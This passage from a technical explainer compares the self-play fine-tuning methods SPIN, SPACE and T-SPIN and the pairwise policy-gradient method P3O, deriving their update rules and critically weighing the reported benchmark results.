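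In an independent experiment, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, ran one round of SPIN from the same starting model with 16,000 UltraChat prompts, and compared it with DPO on 16,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They also measured AlpacaEval scores, the percentage of a model's answers that GPT-4 prefers to those of an older OpenAI model.

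| Model | Leaderboard average | GSM8k | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.7 | 38.7 | 70.36 | 5.90 |
| SPIN, one round | 59.1 | 38.1 | 90.11 | 6.55 |
| DPO | 59.7 | 40.6 | 84.66 | 6.64 |

SPIN raised the AlpacaEval score by almost 20 points, while the leaderboard average barely changed. DPO gained more than SPIN on the leaderboard but less on AlpacaEval. A model's position on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about whether people would prefer its answers. SPIN's lead over DPO in the original paper is based on leaderboard scores.

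The GSM8k column casts doubt on another of the original results. Liu and colleagues scored this test with a different program, and the model got 38.7 before SPIN training, about the same as Chen and colleagues measured after four rounds. SPIN did not improve that score. Part of the original 12-point gain may therefore have come from the model learning to format its answers for the scoring program rather than getting better at mathematics. But Liu and colleagues' run was also much smaller, so it does not rule out a real gain from more data or more rounds.

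MT-Bench is closer to what DPO is meant to improve, and the evidence there favours DPO. Zephyr scored 7.34 and SPIN 6.78, although Chen and colleagues describe SPIN's results as comparable on this benchmark too. The two papers' scales may differ, however, because Tunstall and colleagues' SFT model scored 6.64 and Chen and colleagues' starting model only 5.94. Comparisons within one laboratory are safer, and in theirs Liu and colleagues found a gap of 0.09 between DPO and SPIN. That gap is probably noise, since Shen and colleagues treat a difference of 0.11 on this benchmark as noise.

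In Shen and colleagues' own experiment, SFT scored 6.77, SPIN 7.04, and SFT followed by DPO 7.60. They ran SPIN for one round on the base Mistral model, without SFT first. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how SPIN compares with DPO, but it suggests that SPIN can replace SFT. SPIN may work well at this stage because a base model's responses are usually much worse than the dataset's, so most of SPIN's labels are right.

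### Rejected responses that are not worse

Liu and colleagues criticise SPIN for ignoring cases where the model's response is as good as the dataset's. Their alternative samples 32 responses to each prompt and compares each with the dataset's response using an embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. In the UltraChat experiment, they discarded the three quarters of the responses most similar to the dataset's and picked a rejected response from the rest.

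With one rejected response per prompt, this raised MT-Bench from SPIN's 6.55 to 6.75 and AlpacaEval from 90.11 to 91.36. Keeping only the least similar responses made the labels even more accurate, according to a reward model, but produced a worse language model. The remaining responses were often off-topic or obviously bad, and a model learns little from pairs that are too easy to tell apart. Wrong labels thus seem to harm SPIN's training somewhat, but avoiding them altogether would also remove many of the most instructive pairs.

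### Self-improvement or distillation?

Chen and colleagues present SPIN as a way for a model to improve without more human data or feedback from a stronger model. Two copies of ChatGPT produced the conversations in UltraChat, the dataset they use, with one playing the user and the other answering, according to the paper that introduced it, *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations (2023)*. Chen and colleagues call the dataset human-annotated, though they mention in their description of the experiment that the dialogues came from OpenAI's models.

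Tunstall and colleagues describe SFT on UltraChat as *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. SPIN needs no new output from the stronger model, so the claim is literally correct. But the theory shows that SPIN moves the model towards the distribution of its dataset, here the distribution of ChatGPT's answers. The model still had plenty to imitate, since SPIN's MT-Bench score of 6.78 is well below the 7.94 that Tunstall and colleagues list for GPT-3.5-turbo, the model they name as UltraChat's source.

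One example in the SPIN paper also looks like imitation. The prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. ChatGPT replies that it lacks the latest data and suggests where to look. After three rounds, SPIN's answer begins with a similar disclaimer, but then gives a growth forecast of 2.3% a year and attributes it to a report by the accounting firm PwC. The model had learned to give the disclaimer without the restraint that should go with it. In another example, the model first confused two addresses in Bonn that the prompt clearly distinguishes, but answered correctly after two rounds. Here SPIN seems to have improved how the model reads a prompt, not just its style.

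Distillation may also inflate the scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4, which judges both, is known to favour long answers and models distilled from it. It might also favour answers in the style of ChatGPT, a closely related model.

Still, distillation does not explain why SPIN improved the model when more SFT on the same ChatGPT responses did not. Even if SPIN is distillation, it would be useful because it improves the model more than SFT does with the same responses.

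SPIN can also train a model to exceed the quality of its dataset, at least according to a reward model. Liu and colleagues also tried SPIN on HH-RLHF, the dataset from the RAFT experiments, with the chosen responses as targets. Before SPIN, the reward model scored the language model's answers above the dataset's 40% of the time. After one round, it did so 78.5% of the time, close to DPO's 80.7%. A model that matched the dataset would win half the time. Chen and colleagues expect a fixed dataset to impose a ceiling, since exact training stops once the model matches it, but an exact update with a small $\lambda$ would overshoot the dataset in a similar way.

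That experiment still relied on preference labels, because people had already selected the chosen responses in HH-RLHF over the alternatives. None of these experiments is a clean test of self-improvement, which would need responses written by people and obtained without a stronger model or preference labels.

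## When does SPIN stop improving or become unstable?

SPIN learns what a good response looks like only from its dataset, so with exact training the dataset sets a ceiling on the model's average reward. In the toy example, where the dataset contains A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, that ceiling is 1.5, although a model that always answered C would get 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that later work should let the target change during training.

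The training signal fades well before the model reaches the ceiling. At the start of every round the average loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, because the policy equals the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that training can lower it by at most the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how easily one could tell a correctly ordered pair from a reversed one. In the first round of the toy example, this divergence is 0.222. After one exact round with $\lambda = 2$, which halves the model's distance from the dataset in log-probabilities, it is 0.056, about a quarter as large. Later rounds can therefore lower the loss much less, even when nothing goes wrong.

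### A condition for exact rounds to converge

Smaller gains would be harmless if the model simply came to rest at the dataset's distribution. Whether it does so depends on $\lambda$. The condition below follows from SPIN's exact-update theorem, although Chen and colleagues do not state it. Dividing the exact update by $p_{\text{data}}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) \log \frac{\pi_t(y|x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)} - \log Z(x)$$

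The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it only keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Each round therefore multiplies the differences between the log-ratios by $1 - 1/\lambda$. These differences shrink to zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda > 1/2$.

The table shows how the probability of C develops in the toy example. It starts at 0.2, and the dataset's value is 0.6.

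| $\lambda$ | Factor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.273 | 0.339 | 0.393 | 0.437 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.398 | 0.504 | 0.553 | 0.577 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.707 | 0.559 | 0.613 | 0.596 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.849 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.910 | 0.012 | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

With $\lambda = 0.75$, the model overshoots but then settles. At exactly $\lambda = 1/2$, the three probabilities go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.009, 0.142 and 0.849, then back again, and repeat this cycle forever. Below 1/2, each swing is larger than the last.

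The SPIN experiments set $\lambda$, which the paper's appendix calls $\beta$, to 0.1 for the first three rounds and 5 for the fourth. These values give factors of −9 and 0.8. Taken literally, a factor of −9 would make the toy model answer C every time after the first round and A, the worst response, every time after the second. Yet scores in the original experiments rose throughout the three rounds at $\lambda = 0.1$.

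### Why real training can stay stable at a small λ

In practice, a round stops far short of the exact minimum. In the toy example, an exact update with $\lambda = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of C against A by $15^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{11}$. The first round of the original experiment took about 1,560 small steps, each on 64 pairs.

Suppose a round covers only a fraction $s$ of the distance to the exact minimum, measured in log-probabilities. The factor then becomes $1 - s/\lambda$, and the rounds converge if $s$ is less than $2\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a round that covers a tenth of the distance reaches the dataset's distribution, and any round that covers less than a fifth brings the model closer to it. The learning rate and the number of steps, which determine $s$, therefore matter as much as $\lambda$, and the threshold of 1/2 is a poor guide to an actual run.

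The theorem also assumes an average over all possible responses, whereas the training set has only one dataset response and one or two model responses per prompt. This probably causes trouble once the model writes about as well as the dataset. The label on a pair then no longer indicates which response is better, but each pair still starts the round with a weight of 0.5. The resulting updates would cancel out over infinitely many pairs but not over 50,000, and a model with 7 billion parameters can memorize many of the arbitrary labels.

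A larger $\lambda$ limits the damage because the policy can reach a given margin with a smaller change in log-probability. At $\lambda = 5$, it needs a fiftieth of the change it needs at $\lambda = 0.1$. Chen and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ as the model approaches the dataset's distribution, as they did in their last round.

### SPACE gives each response its own term

In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five rounds and found that its average score peaked in the third round and then fell. They attribute this to the loss, which depends only on the gap between the dataset's response and the model's. If the two responses are identical, the gap is zero for every policy, so every policy has the same loss on that pair.

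The loss is flat for a single pair of identical responses, but this does not make it flat over the whole dataset, because two long responses drawn from the same distribution are almost never identical. The proof by Chen and colleagues also shows that, when the distributions match, leaving the model unchanged still minimises the average loss. I think overshooting and memorised labels are likelier causes of the decline than a flat loss.

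SPACE borrows a method from statistics called *noise contrastive estimation*, which learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from noise. The dataset's responses are the real samples and the model's own responses are the noise. If the model writes $\mu$ responses for each one in the dataset, the probability that a given response is real is $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + \mu\pi_t)$. SPACE puts the policy in training in place of the unknown $p_{\text{data}}$,

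$$h_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x) + \mu\,\pi_t(y|x)}$$

and trains this classifier with the usual loss for telling two classes apart:

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log h_\theta(y) + \mu \log\big(1 - h_\theta(y')\big)\big]$$

As before, $y$ comes from the dataset and $y'$ from the model at the start of the round. In the toy example with $\mu = 1$, a perfect classifier would assign C a 75% probability of being real, B 50% and A 17%. The only policy that gives these values is the dataset's distribution.

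SPACE's loss has a separate term for each response, so it depends on the level of each probability as well as on the margin. The two policies in the discussion of DPO had the same margin of C over B, but one raised C from 0.2 to 0.5, while the other lowered C to 0.1 and B to 0.03. DPO gives both a loss of 0.182. SPACE gives the first 0.742 and the second 1.194, so it favours the policy that makes the chosen response more likely. In the first round of the experiments, the dataset's responses lost probability under SPIN and gained it under SPACE. In later rounds of SPACE, the implicit reward of these responses stayed around zero.

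The exact gradient shows where the pushing stops:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\sum_y \frac{\mu\,\pi_t(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y|x) + \mu\,\pi_t(y|x)}\,\big[p_{\text{data}}(y|x) - \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

Each response moves up or down until its probability equals its share of the dataset. (The theorem in the paper prints $\pi_t$ instead of $\pi_\theta$ inside the bracket, but the proof derives the version above.)

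Wang and colleagues prove that SPACE's loss reaches its minimum at the dataset's distribution, and that a model that reaches this distribution stays there in the next round. They present this as an advantage over SPIN, but SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ also has both properties, since its factor is then 0. If $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the two methods even have the same gradient at the start of a round. Any advantage of SPACE must therefore come from later in the round, or from SPIN usually being run with a much smaller $\lambda$. Running SPIN with $\lambda = 1$ could separate these explanations, but they do not report which value their SPIN runs used.

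### The SPACE experiments

The experiments started from the base model Mistral-7B and the Zephyr SFT model used in the original SPIN experiments. Both were trained on 50,000 prompts and responses from UltraChat, with two epochs per round and $\mu = 1$. The score is an average over ten tests. Six come from the original SPIN paper, and the others include IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words.

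| Starting model | Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral-7B | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr SFT | SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr SFT | SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

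SPACE improved in every round on both models. Its final lead over SPIN's best round was 3.1 points on Mistral-7B but only 0.75 on the Zephyr model, where SPIN did better on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B started at 37.68 and ended at 46.02 with SPACE but at 34.70 with SPIN.

Wang and colleagues also ran self-play versions of two relatives of DPO, including IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of the widest possible one. With IPO, the Zephyr model's average score rose from 44.88 to 46.70 in two rounds, then fell to 44.76 by the fifth. This fits their view that losses based on gaps are fragile, though it does not show which part of the mechanism caused the decline.

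The SFT baselines were three Mistral-7B models, trained on 100,000 UltraChat examples, 200,000 examples, and the same 200,000 duplicated to make 400,000. SFT performance levelled off, and two rounds of SPACE with 50,000 examples scored higher than all three baselines.

Unlike the original SPIN experiment, SPACE trains on the same number of responses in each round. Training for more epochs in the first round still did not match the second round, so new responses or the new reference model must help, at least with this loss.

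Generating more responses per prompt helped only at first. Using three generated responses for every dataset response raised the first-round score on Mistral-7B from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both settings scored 51.83. The extra responses also lengthened a round from about 4 hours to more than 11 on eight H100 GPUs.

### T-SPIN adds a response from the initial model

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* proposes another remedy, triplet-based self-play fine-tuning (T-SPIN). It names two faults in SPIN. The first is the vanishing gap. The second is that SPIN trains on the implicit reward, but the model generates responses according to their probability. If a round lowers A's probability from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises C's from 0.2 to 0.35, C has the higher reward but A is still more likely. In the second round of SPIN on the Zephyr model, the dataset's response had the higher reward but the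 lower probability in nearly half of the training pairs.

Against the vanishing gap, T-SPIN adds a third response $y_0$, which the initial model writes once for each prompt before training begins. The loss asks the policy to rank the dataset's response above the current model's, and the current model's above the initial model's:

$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y')\big) + \gamma\,\ell\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y') - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big]$$

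Here all probabilities are conditional on the prompt, and $\gamma$ (written $\beta$ in the paper) weights the second comparison. The initial model's responses can be very poor. For example, when one prompt asks for a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis, the model replies with ten questions about the organisation. Even when the current model's responses are as good as the dataset's, they are still easy to distinguish from responses like this.

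T-SPIN removes the reference model from the two-player game by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus for the player that writes responses. That player's optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{c(x,y)/\alpha}$, where $c$ is the other player's scoring function, and $\pi_t$ no longer appears in it. The score that corresponds to a policy is $\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, up to a constant, so reward and probability always rank responses to a prompt in the same order. Training also needs no reference model in memory, which roughly offsets the overhead of a third response.

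But the reference model did something useful. The reasoning behind SPIN's exact update, applied to the first term of the T-SPIN loss, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

without the factor $\pi_t$ in front. If the model already matches the dataset, the ratio is 1 for every response, and the exact minimum makes all responses equally likely. The second term corrects this only slightly. With the paper's settings of $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, a toy model that had reached the dataset's 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would move to about 0.26, 0.36 and 0.38. For a real language model, a nearly uniform distribution over all possible texts would be gibberish. T-SPIN thus depends even more than SPIN on training that stops early, and the paper offers no theorem that it converges to the dataset's distribution. The case for its stability is experimental.

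Removing the reference model also makes the loss sensitive to length. If every token has probability 0.8, a 200-token response has a log-probability about 22 lower than a 100-token response. With SPIN's ratio, every pair starts with a gap of zero regardless of length. In the T-SPIN loss as written, a pair starts with a weight near 1 if its dataset response is much longer than the generated one, and near 0 if it is much shorter.

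### The T-SPIN experiments

These experiments use the same models and 50,000 training examples as the SPACE experiments. Eight of the ten tests are also the same, but two harder reasoning tests replace ARC and TruthfulQA, so the averages are lower. The SFT models were trained on all 200,000 examples.

| Starting model | Method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
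| Mistral-7B (SFT: 44.17) | SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Mistral-7B (SFT: 44.17) | T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |
| Zephyr SFT (SFT: 42.01) | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr SFT (SFT: 42.01) | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

T-SPIN improved in every round and finished about 1 to 1.5 points above SFT while using a quarter as many examples. With the same 50,000 examples, two rounds of T-SPIN scored 42.56 on the Zephyr model, compared with 40.65 for two epochs of SFT.

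SPIN, by contrast, never reached the SFT score on either model. This conflicts with the original SPIN paper, where another epoch of SFT on the same dataset lowered the Zephyr model's average by almost a point. About 95% of the SFT gain here came from GSM8K and IFEval, as did almost 90% of T-SPIN's gain. The Zephyr model had already learned to follow instructions, yet it started at 2.76% on IFEval, well below the untuned Mistral-7B's 23.63%. The low starting score looks like the result of a mismatch between the prompt format and the model, which almost any further training in that format could fix.

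An ablation on the Zephyr model tested the two changes separately. Without the initial model's responses, T-SPIN fell to 39.45 in the second round, then rose to 41.63 and ended at 41.79. Those responses therefore account for 1.7 points of T-SPIN's final score. The loss in this variant depends only on the gap between the dataset's response and the current model's. The vanishing of that gap is supposed to cause SPIN's trouble, yet the variant's average did not fall in the last three rounds. Another variant, which kept all three responses but restored the reference model, did worse than T-SPIN in every round.

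### How far to trust the comparisons

SPACE and T-SPIN come from the same laboratory and have the same first author, so neither paper is an independent test of the other. Their SPIN baselines also overlap. The two papers give identical SPIN scores on all eight shared tests for the third round on the Zephyr model, but their scores for the other rounds differ. In the fifth round, SPIN scores 11.75% on IFEval in one paper and 22.88% in the other. Single scores are weak evidence when two runs of the same method can differ by 11 points, and neither paper reports the spread over repeated runs.

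Other groups have noticed the instability too, so it probably does not depend on one laboratory's code. Wang and colleagues cite Alami and colleagues (2024), who draw the rejected responses from a mix of earlier models, and Yang and colleagues (2025), who filter the generated responses before training.

The decline may depend on the settings, however. In the SPACE experiments, the Zephyr model's average on the original six tests rises from 57.4 to 61.2 over three rounds of SPIN, then falls to 60.6 in the fourth. Chen and colleagues reached 63.0 after three rounds and 63.2 after four, using a lower learning rate from the third round on and a larger $\lambda$ in the fourth. Neither later paper reports whether its SPIN runs included these changes. If they did not, SPACE and T-SPIN are partly fixing a problem that the original recipe had already reduced.

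Stopping SPIN early would be an even simpler remedy, but a rough comparison using the tables suggests that T-SPIN and SPACE do more than prevent a late decline. T-SPIN finished ahead of SPIN's best round, chosen with hindsight, by 2.3 points on the Zephyr model and 2.4 on Mistral-7B. SPACE's lead over that round was large only on Mistral-7B. T-SPIN and SPACE both average about 51 on the eight shared tests on Mistral-7B. On the Zephyr model, T-SPIN is almost 2 points ahead of SPACE, with nearly all of the difference coming from IFEval.

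Neither paper includes DPO trained on labelled preferences. The self-play version of IPO does not replace it, because its rejected responses come from the model and its chosen ones from UltraChat, as in SPIN. All ten tests in each paper measure knowledge, reasoning or compliance with checkable instructions, so they don't show whether people would prefer answers from a model trained with SPACE or T-SPIN.

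## How does P3O learn from the difference between two rewards?

RAFT and SPIN use only the ranking of two responses. P3O also uses how much better one is than the other, scaling each update by the gap between their rewards. Wu and colleagues derived this rule from the ordinary policy gradient, so P3O optimizes the same objective as PPO but doesn't need a critic.

### Deriving the pairwise gradient

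For a fixed prompt, the policy gradient is a sum over all responses, each weighted by its reward:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y_1} r(y_1)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y_1)$$

Subtracting a baseline does not change this sum, and the usual baseline is the policy's average reward. Written out, that average is itself a sum over responses:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y_1} \Big[ r(y_1) - \sum_{y_2} \pi_\theta(y_2)\, r(y_2) \Big] \nabla \pi_\theta(y_1)$$

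Because the probabilities $\pi_\theta(y_2)$ sum to 1, we can also move $r(y_1)$ inside the inner sum:

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y_1,\, y_2} \pi_\theta(y_2)\, \big[ r(y_1) - r(y_2) \big]\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y_1)$$

PPO trains a critic to predict the average reward. P3O instead uses the reward of a second randomly sampled response, because that reward equals the average in expectation.

The labels $y_1$ and $y_2$ are arbitrary, so we can swap them and average the two versions. Writing $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ then gives

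$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ \big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\, \big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2)\big) \Big]$$

In practice, the two responses come from a slightly older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Let $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(y_i)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)$ be the probability ratio for a whole response, rather than for a single token as before. Multiplying the expression inside the average by $\rho_1 \rho_2$ corrects for sampling from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ instead of $\pi_\theta$. P3O also subtracts a KL penalty from each reward before taking the difference, so $r(y)$ becomes $r(y) - \beta[\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$.

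In the toy example, training adjusts one score, or *logit*, for each of A, B and C. Training on a pair raises the logit of the better response and lowers that of the worse response, each by half the reward difference. The third response's logit doesn't change.

| Pair | Chance of drawing it | Push up and down | Average effect on A | on B | on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 0.30 | 0.5 | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0 |
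| C and A | 0.20 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| C and B | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Same response twice | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −0.35 | +0.09 | +0.26 |

The totals match the exact policy gradient, in which each logit moves by the response's probability times its advantage: $0.5 \times (-0.7)$, $0.3 \times 0.3$ and $0.2 \times 1.3$.

P3O compares each response with only one other, so its baseline is a noisy estimate of the average reward. C's baseline is 0 if the other response is A and 1 if it is B, while the true average is 0.7. P3O also treats the whole response as one action, so it reinforces every token in the better response equally, including the tokens of a sentence that made it worse. PPO's critic can in principle distinguish good tokens from bad ones, although Wu and colleagues doubt that this is worth the trouble when the reward model scores only complete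 responses.

### Two ways to clip

Like PPO, P3O takes several steps on each batch, so it needs a limit on how far one batch can move the policy. Wu and colleagues propose two versions of this limit.

*Separate clipping* applies PPO's rule to each response, with the reward difference in the role of the advantage:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} \min\big(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_i\big), \qquad \hat{A}_1 = (r_1 - r_2)\,\rho_2, \quad \hat{A}_2 = (r_2 - r_1)\,\rho_1$$

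Training treats $\hat{A}_1$ and $\hat{A}_2$ as constants when it computes the gradient. Suppose the model draws C and A, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Training on this pair stops raising C's probability once it reaches 0.24 and stops lowering A's once it falls to 0.40.

*Joint clipping* limits the gap between the two log-probabilities instead. Let $M = \log \pi_\theta(y_1) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2)$, let $M_{\text{old}}$ be its value under the old policy, and let $W = (r_1 - r_2)\rho_1\rho_2$, again held constant. The objective is

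$$\min\big(W M,\; W\, \mathrm{clip}(M,\, M_{\text{old}} - \epsilon,\, M_{\text{old}} + \epsilon)\big)$$

At the start, C is 0.4 times as likely as A. Joint clipping stops raising this ratio when it reaches $0.4 \times e^{0.2} \approx 0.49$, for example when C has probability 0.22 and A has 0.45. Before clipping takes effect, both versions follow the pairwise gradient, apart from a constant factor.

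Joint clipping shares a weakness with DPO, because it controls the relative probability of the two responses but not their individual probabilities. If C fell to 0.10 and A to 0.21, the ratio would still be below 0.49 and the limit would not apply. The factor $\rho_1\rho_2$ offers some protection, since it would have dropped to 0.21 by then, making the pair's gradient only about a fifth as large.

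Both limits apply to whole responses, which makes them much tighter than PPO's per-token limits. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, the response becomes 22% more likely, which exceeds a limit of 20%. PPO would allow each of those tokens to become 20% more likely.

In an ablation, clipping gave joint P3O more reward for the same KL divergence, mainly early in training, but slightly lowered the final reward. It helped most at higher learning rates, because the ratios stay close to 1 when the learning rate is low.

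### Adding a constant to the reward

Because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, Wu and colleagues call two reward functions *equivalent* if they differ by an amount $\delta(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards contain the same information about preferences, so an algorithm should arguably treat them the same way. P3O does, because $\delta(x)$ cancels in $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$. If we add 5 to every toy reward, the pushes are still −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26.

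PPO's advantage is also a difference, but between a reward and the critic's prediction of it. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.7 in the toy example, and then every reward rises by 5. Until the critic's prediction adjusts, the advantages are 4.3 for A, 5.3 for B and 6.3 for C instead of −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, so PPO raises the probability of A whenever the model samples it. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can respond differently to equivalent rewards if the critic starts from the same parameters in both cases.

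In the toy example, the average gradient would remain correct because a constant baseline doesn't change it, but the gradient would be noisier. Longer responses would also introduce a bias. Generalised advantage estimation passes the unexpected 5 points back from the last token, shrinking them by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.95, the last token gets 5 extra points and a token 50 places earlier gets about 0.4. Tokens that lead to an early end therefore look better than they are, so a stale critic would temporarily bias training towards short responses after an upward shift and long ones after a downward shift.

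The difference disappears once the critic's predictions have also risen by $\delta(x)$, because the advantages are then the same as before. A shift that is the same for every prompt is easy to learn, since the critic has to change only one constant. Implementations that normalise rewards or advantages remove much of such a shift immediately. InstructGPT's critic began as a copy of the reward model, so it would probably have started with some of the shift built in. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes identical starting parameters.

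A shift that varies from prompt to prompt is harder for the critic to handle, because it must learn how high the reward model tends to score each kind of prompt and may see each prompt only a few times. Reward models trained on comparisons can have such shifts, since nothing in their training data rules them out. A second response to the same prompt then has a real advantage over the critic's learned prediction. But the theorem does not show how large the advantage is, and the experiments in the P3O paper compare whole algorithms rather than testing how PPO responds to shifted rewards. These shifts are a plausible cause of some of PPO's instability, but the argument does not show that they are a major one.

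### When the distances are wrong

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change P3O's update, but the update depends heavily on the differences between rewards. Suppose that C's reward in the toy example rises from 2 to 20. The order is the same, so RAFT selects the same responses as before, but P3O's pushes change to −2.15 for A, −0.99 for B and 3.14 for C.

B's push has changed sign, although B's reward and rank are the same. The average reward is now 4.3, well above B's reward of 1, so B counts as a poor response. B still gains 0.15 from its comparisons with A, but it now loses 1.14 from those with C.

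If C really is that good, P3O's update is correct, because moving probability from B to C would greatly increase the reward. But the reward model's score of 20 may be an error. The Bradley–Terry loss hardly penalizes such an error, since a difference of 10 already implies a preference probability of 99.995% and a difference of 19 adds almost nothing. Training therefore gives the reward model little information about the size of large differences, which affect P3O's updates most. RAFT would also select a response with an undeserved high score, but that one score could not dominate an entire batch.

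### The experiments on summaries and conversations

Wu and colleagues tested P3O on two tasks. The first was TL;DR, in which a model summarises Reddit posts. They used a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters and a reward model based on GPT-J, an open model of the same size. The second task was answering prompts from HH, the dataset of assistant conversations also used in the RAFT experiments. For this task, they trained the 1-billion and 6-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, an open family of models, using another reward model based on GPT-J.

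The main measure was the *KL–reward frontier*, which compares the policy's average reward with its KL divergence from the SFT model. Both were measured every 500 gradient steps, on 200 test prompts for TL;DR and 280 for HH. A method is more efficient if it reaches the same reward at a smaller divergence. This is fairer than comparing final rewards alone, because a large divergence is a warning sign of reward hacking.

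The DPO baseline in these experiments is an online variant of the usual offline method. The model generates two new responses, and the trained reward model labels the pair, marking $y_1$ as preferred with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. DPO's loss is then applied to the labelled pair. This *online DPO* needs a reward model and constant sampling, both of which ordinary DPO avoids. The results therefore compare P3O's loss with DPO's when both learn from the same reward model, but they do not show whether P3O beats DPO on a fixed set of human labels.

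On TL;DR, jointly clipped P3O reached almost the same top reward as the other methods at a lower KL divergence. Online DPO learned faster, but its KL divergence was 25% higher at the same reward. Separately clipped P3O reached a slightly higher reward than the joint version but had a worse trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so Wu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. On HH, they compared the separate version with PPO and the joint version with online DPO, and P3O had the better trade-off in both cases, including at both model sizes against PPO. The gains in reward were between 0.1 and 0.3.

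For direct comparisons on HH, the researchers took each method's checkpoint with the highest reward and used joint clipping for P3O:

| Model | Average reward | KL divergence per response | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | −1.195 | 0 | 112.7 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.02 | 109.0 |
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.83 | 80.5 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.01 | 88.8 |

P3O and online DPO reached practically the same reward, but online DPO moved 22% further from the SFT model. PPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest reward gain. P3O gained 0.091 reward per unit of divergence, compared with 0.083 for PPO and 0.075 for online DPO. P3O was therefore only modestly more efficient than PPO at these checkpoints, and much of its higher reward came from moving further from the SFT model.

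GPT-4 then judged which of two responses was more helpful. P3O won 57.0% of the comparisons with PPO and 69.3% of those with the SFT model. Online DPO won 45.4% of its comparisons with P3O, although the reward model had scored online DPO's responses higher 49.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this gap as a sign that online DPO's extra divergence harmed its text in ways the reward model did not detect.

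That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. GPT-4 found neither response adequate in about 3% of all comparisons, so P3O's win rate against online DPO may have been as low as 52%. The paper does not state the number of comparisons. If it was 280, as for the curves, a split at least as uneven as 45.4 to 54.6 would occur by chance about one time in eight. The evidence that P3O beats PPO is stronger, since on the same assumption a split at least as uneven as 57 to 43 would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. Length cannot explain this result, because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and P3O's were a quarter shorter than PPO's.

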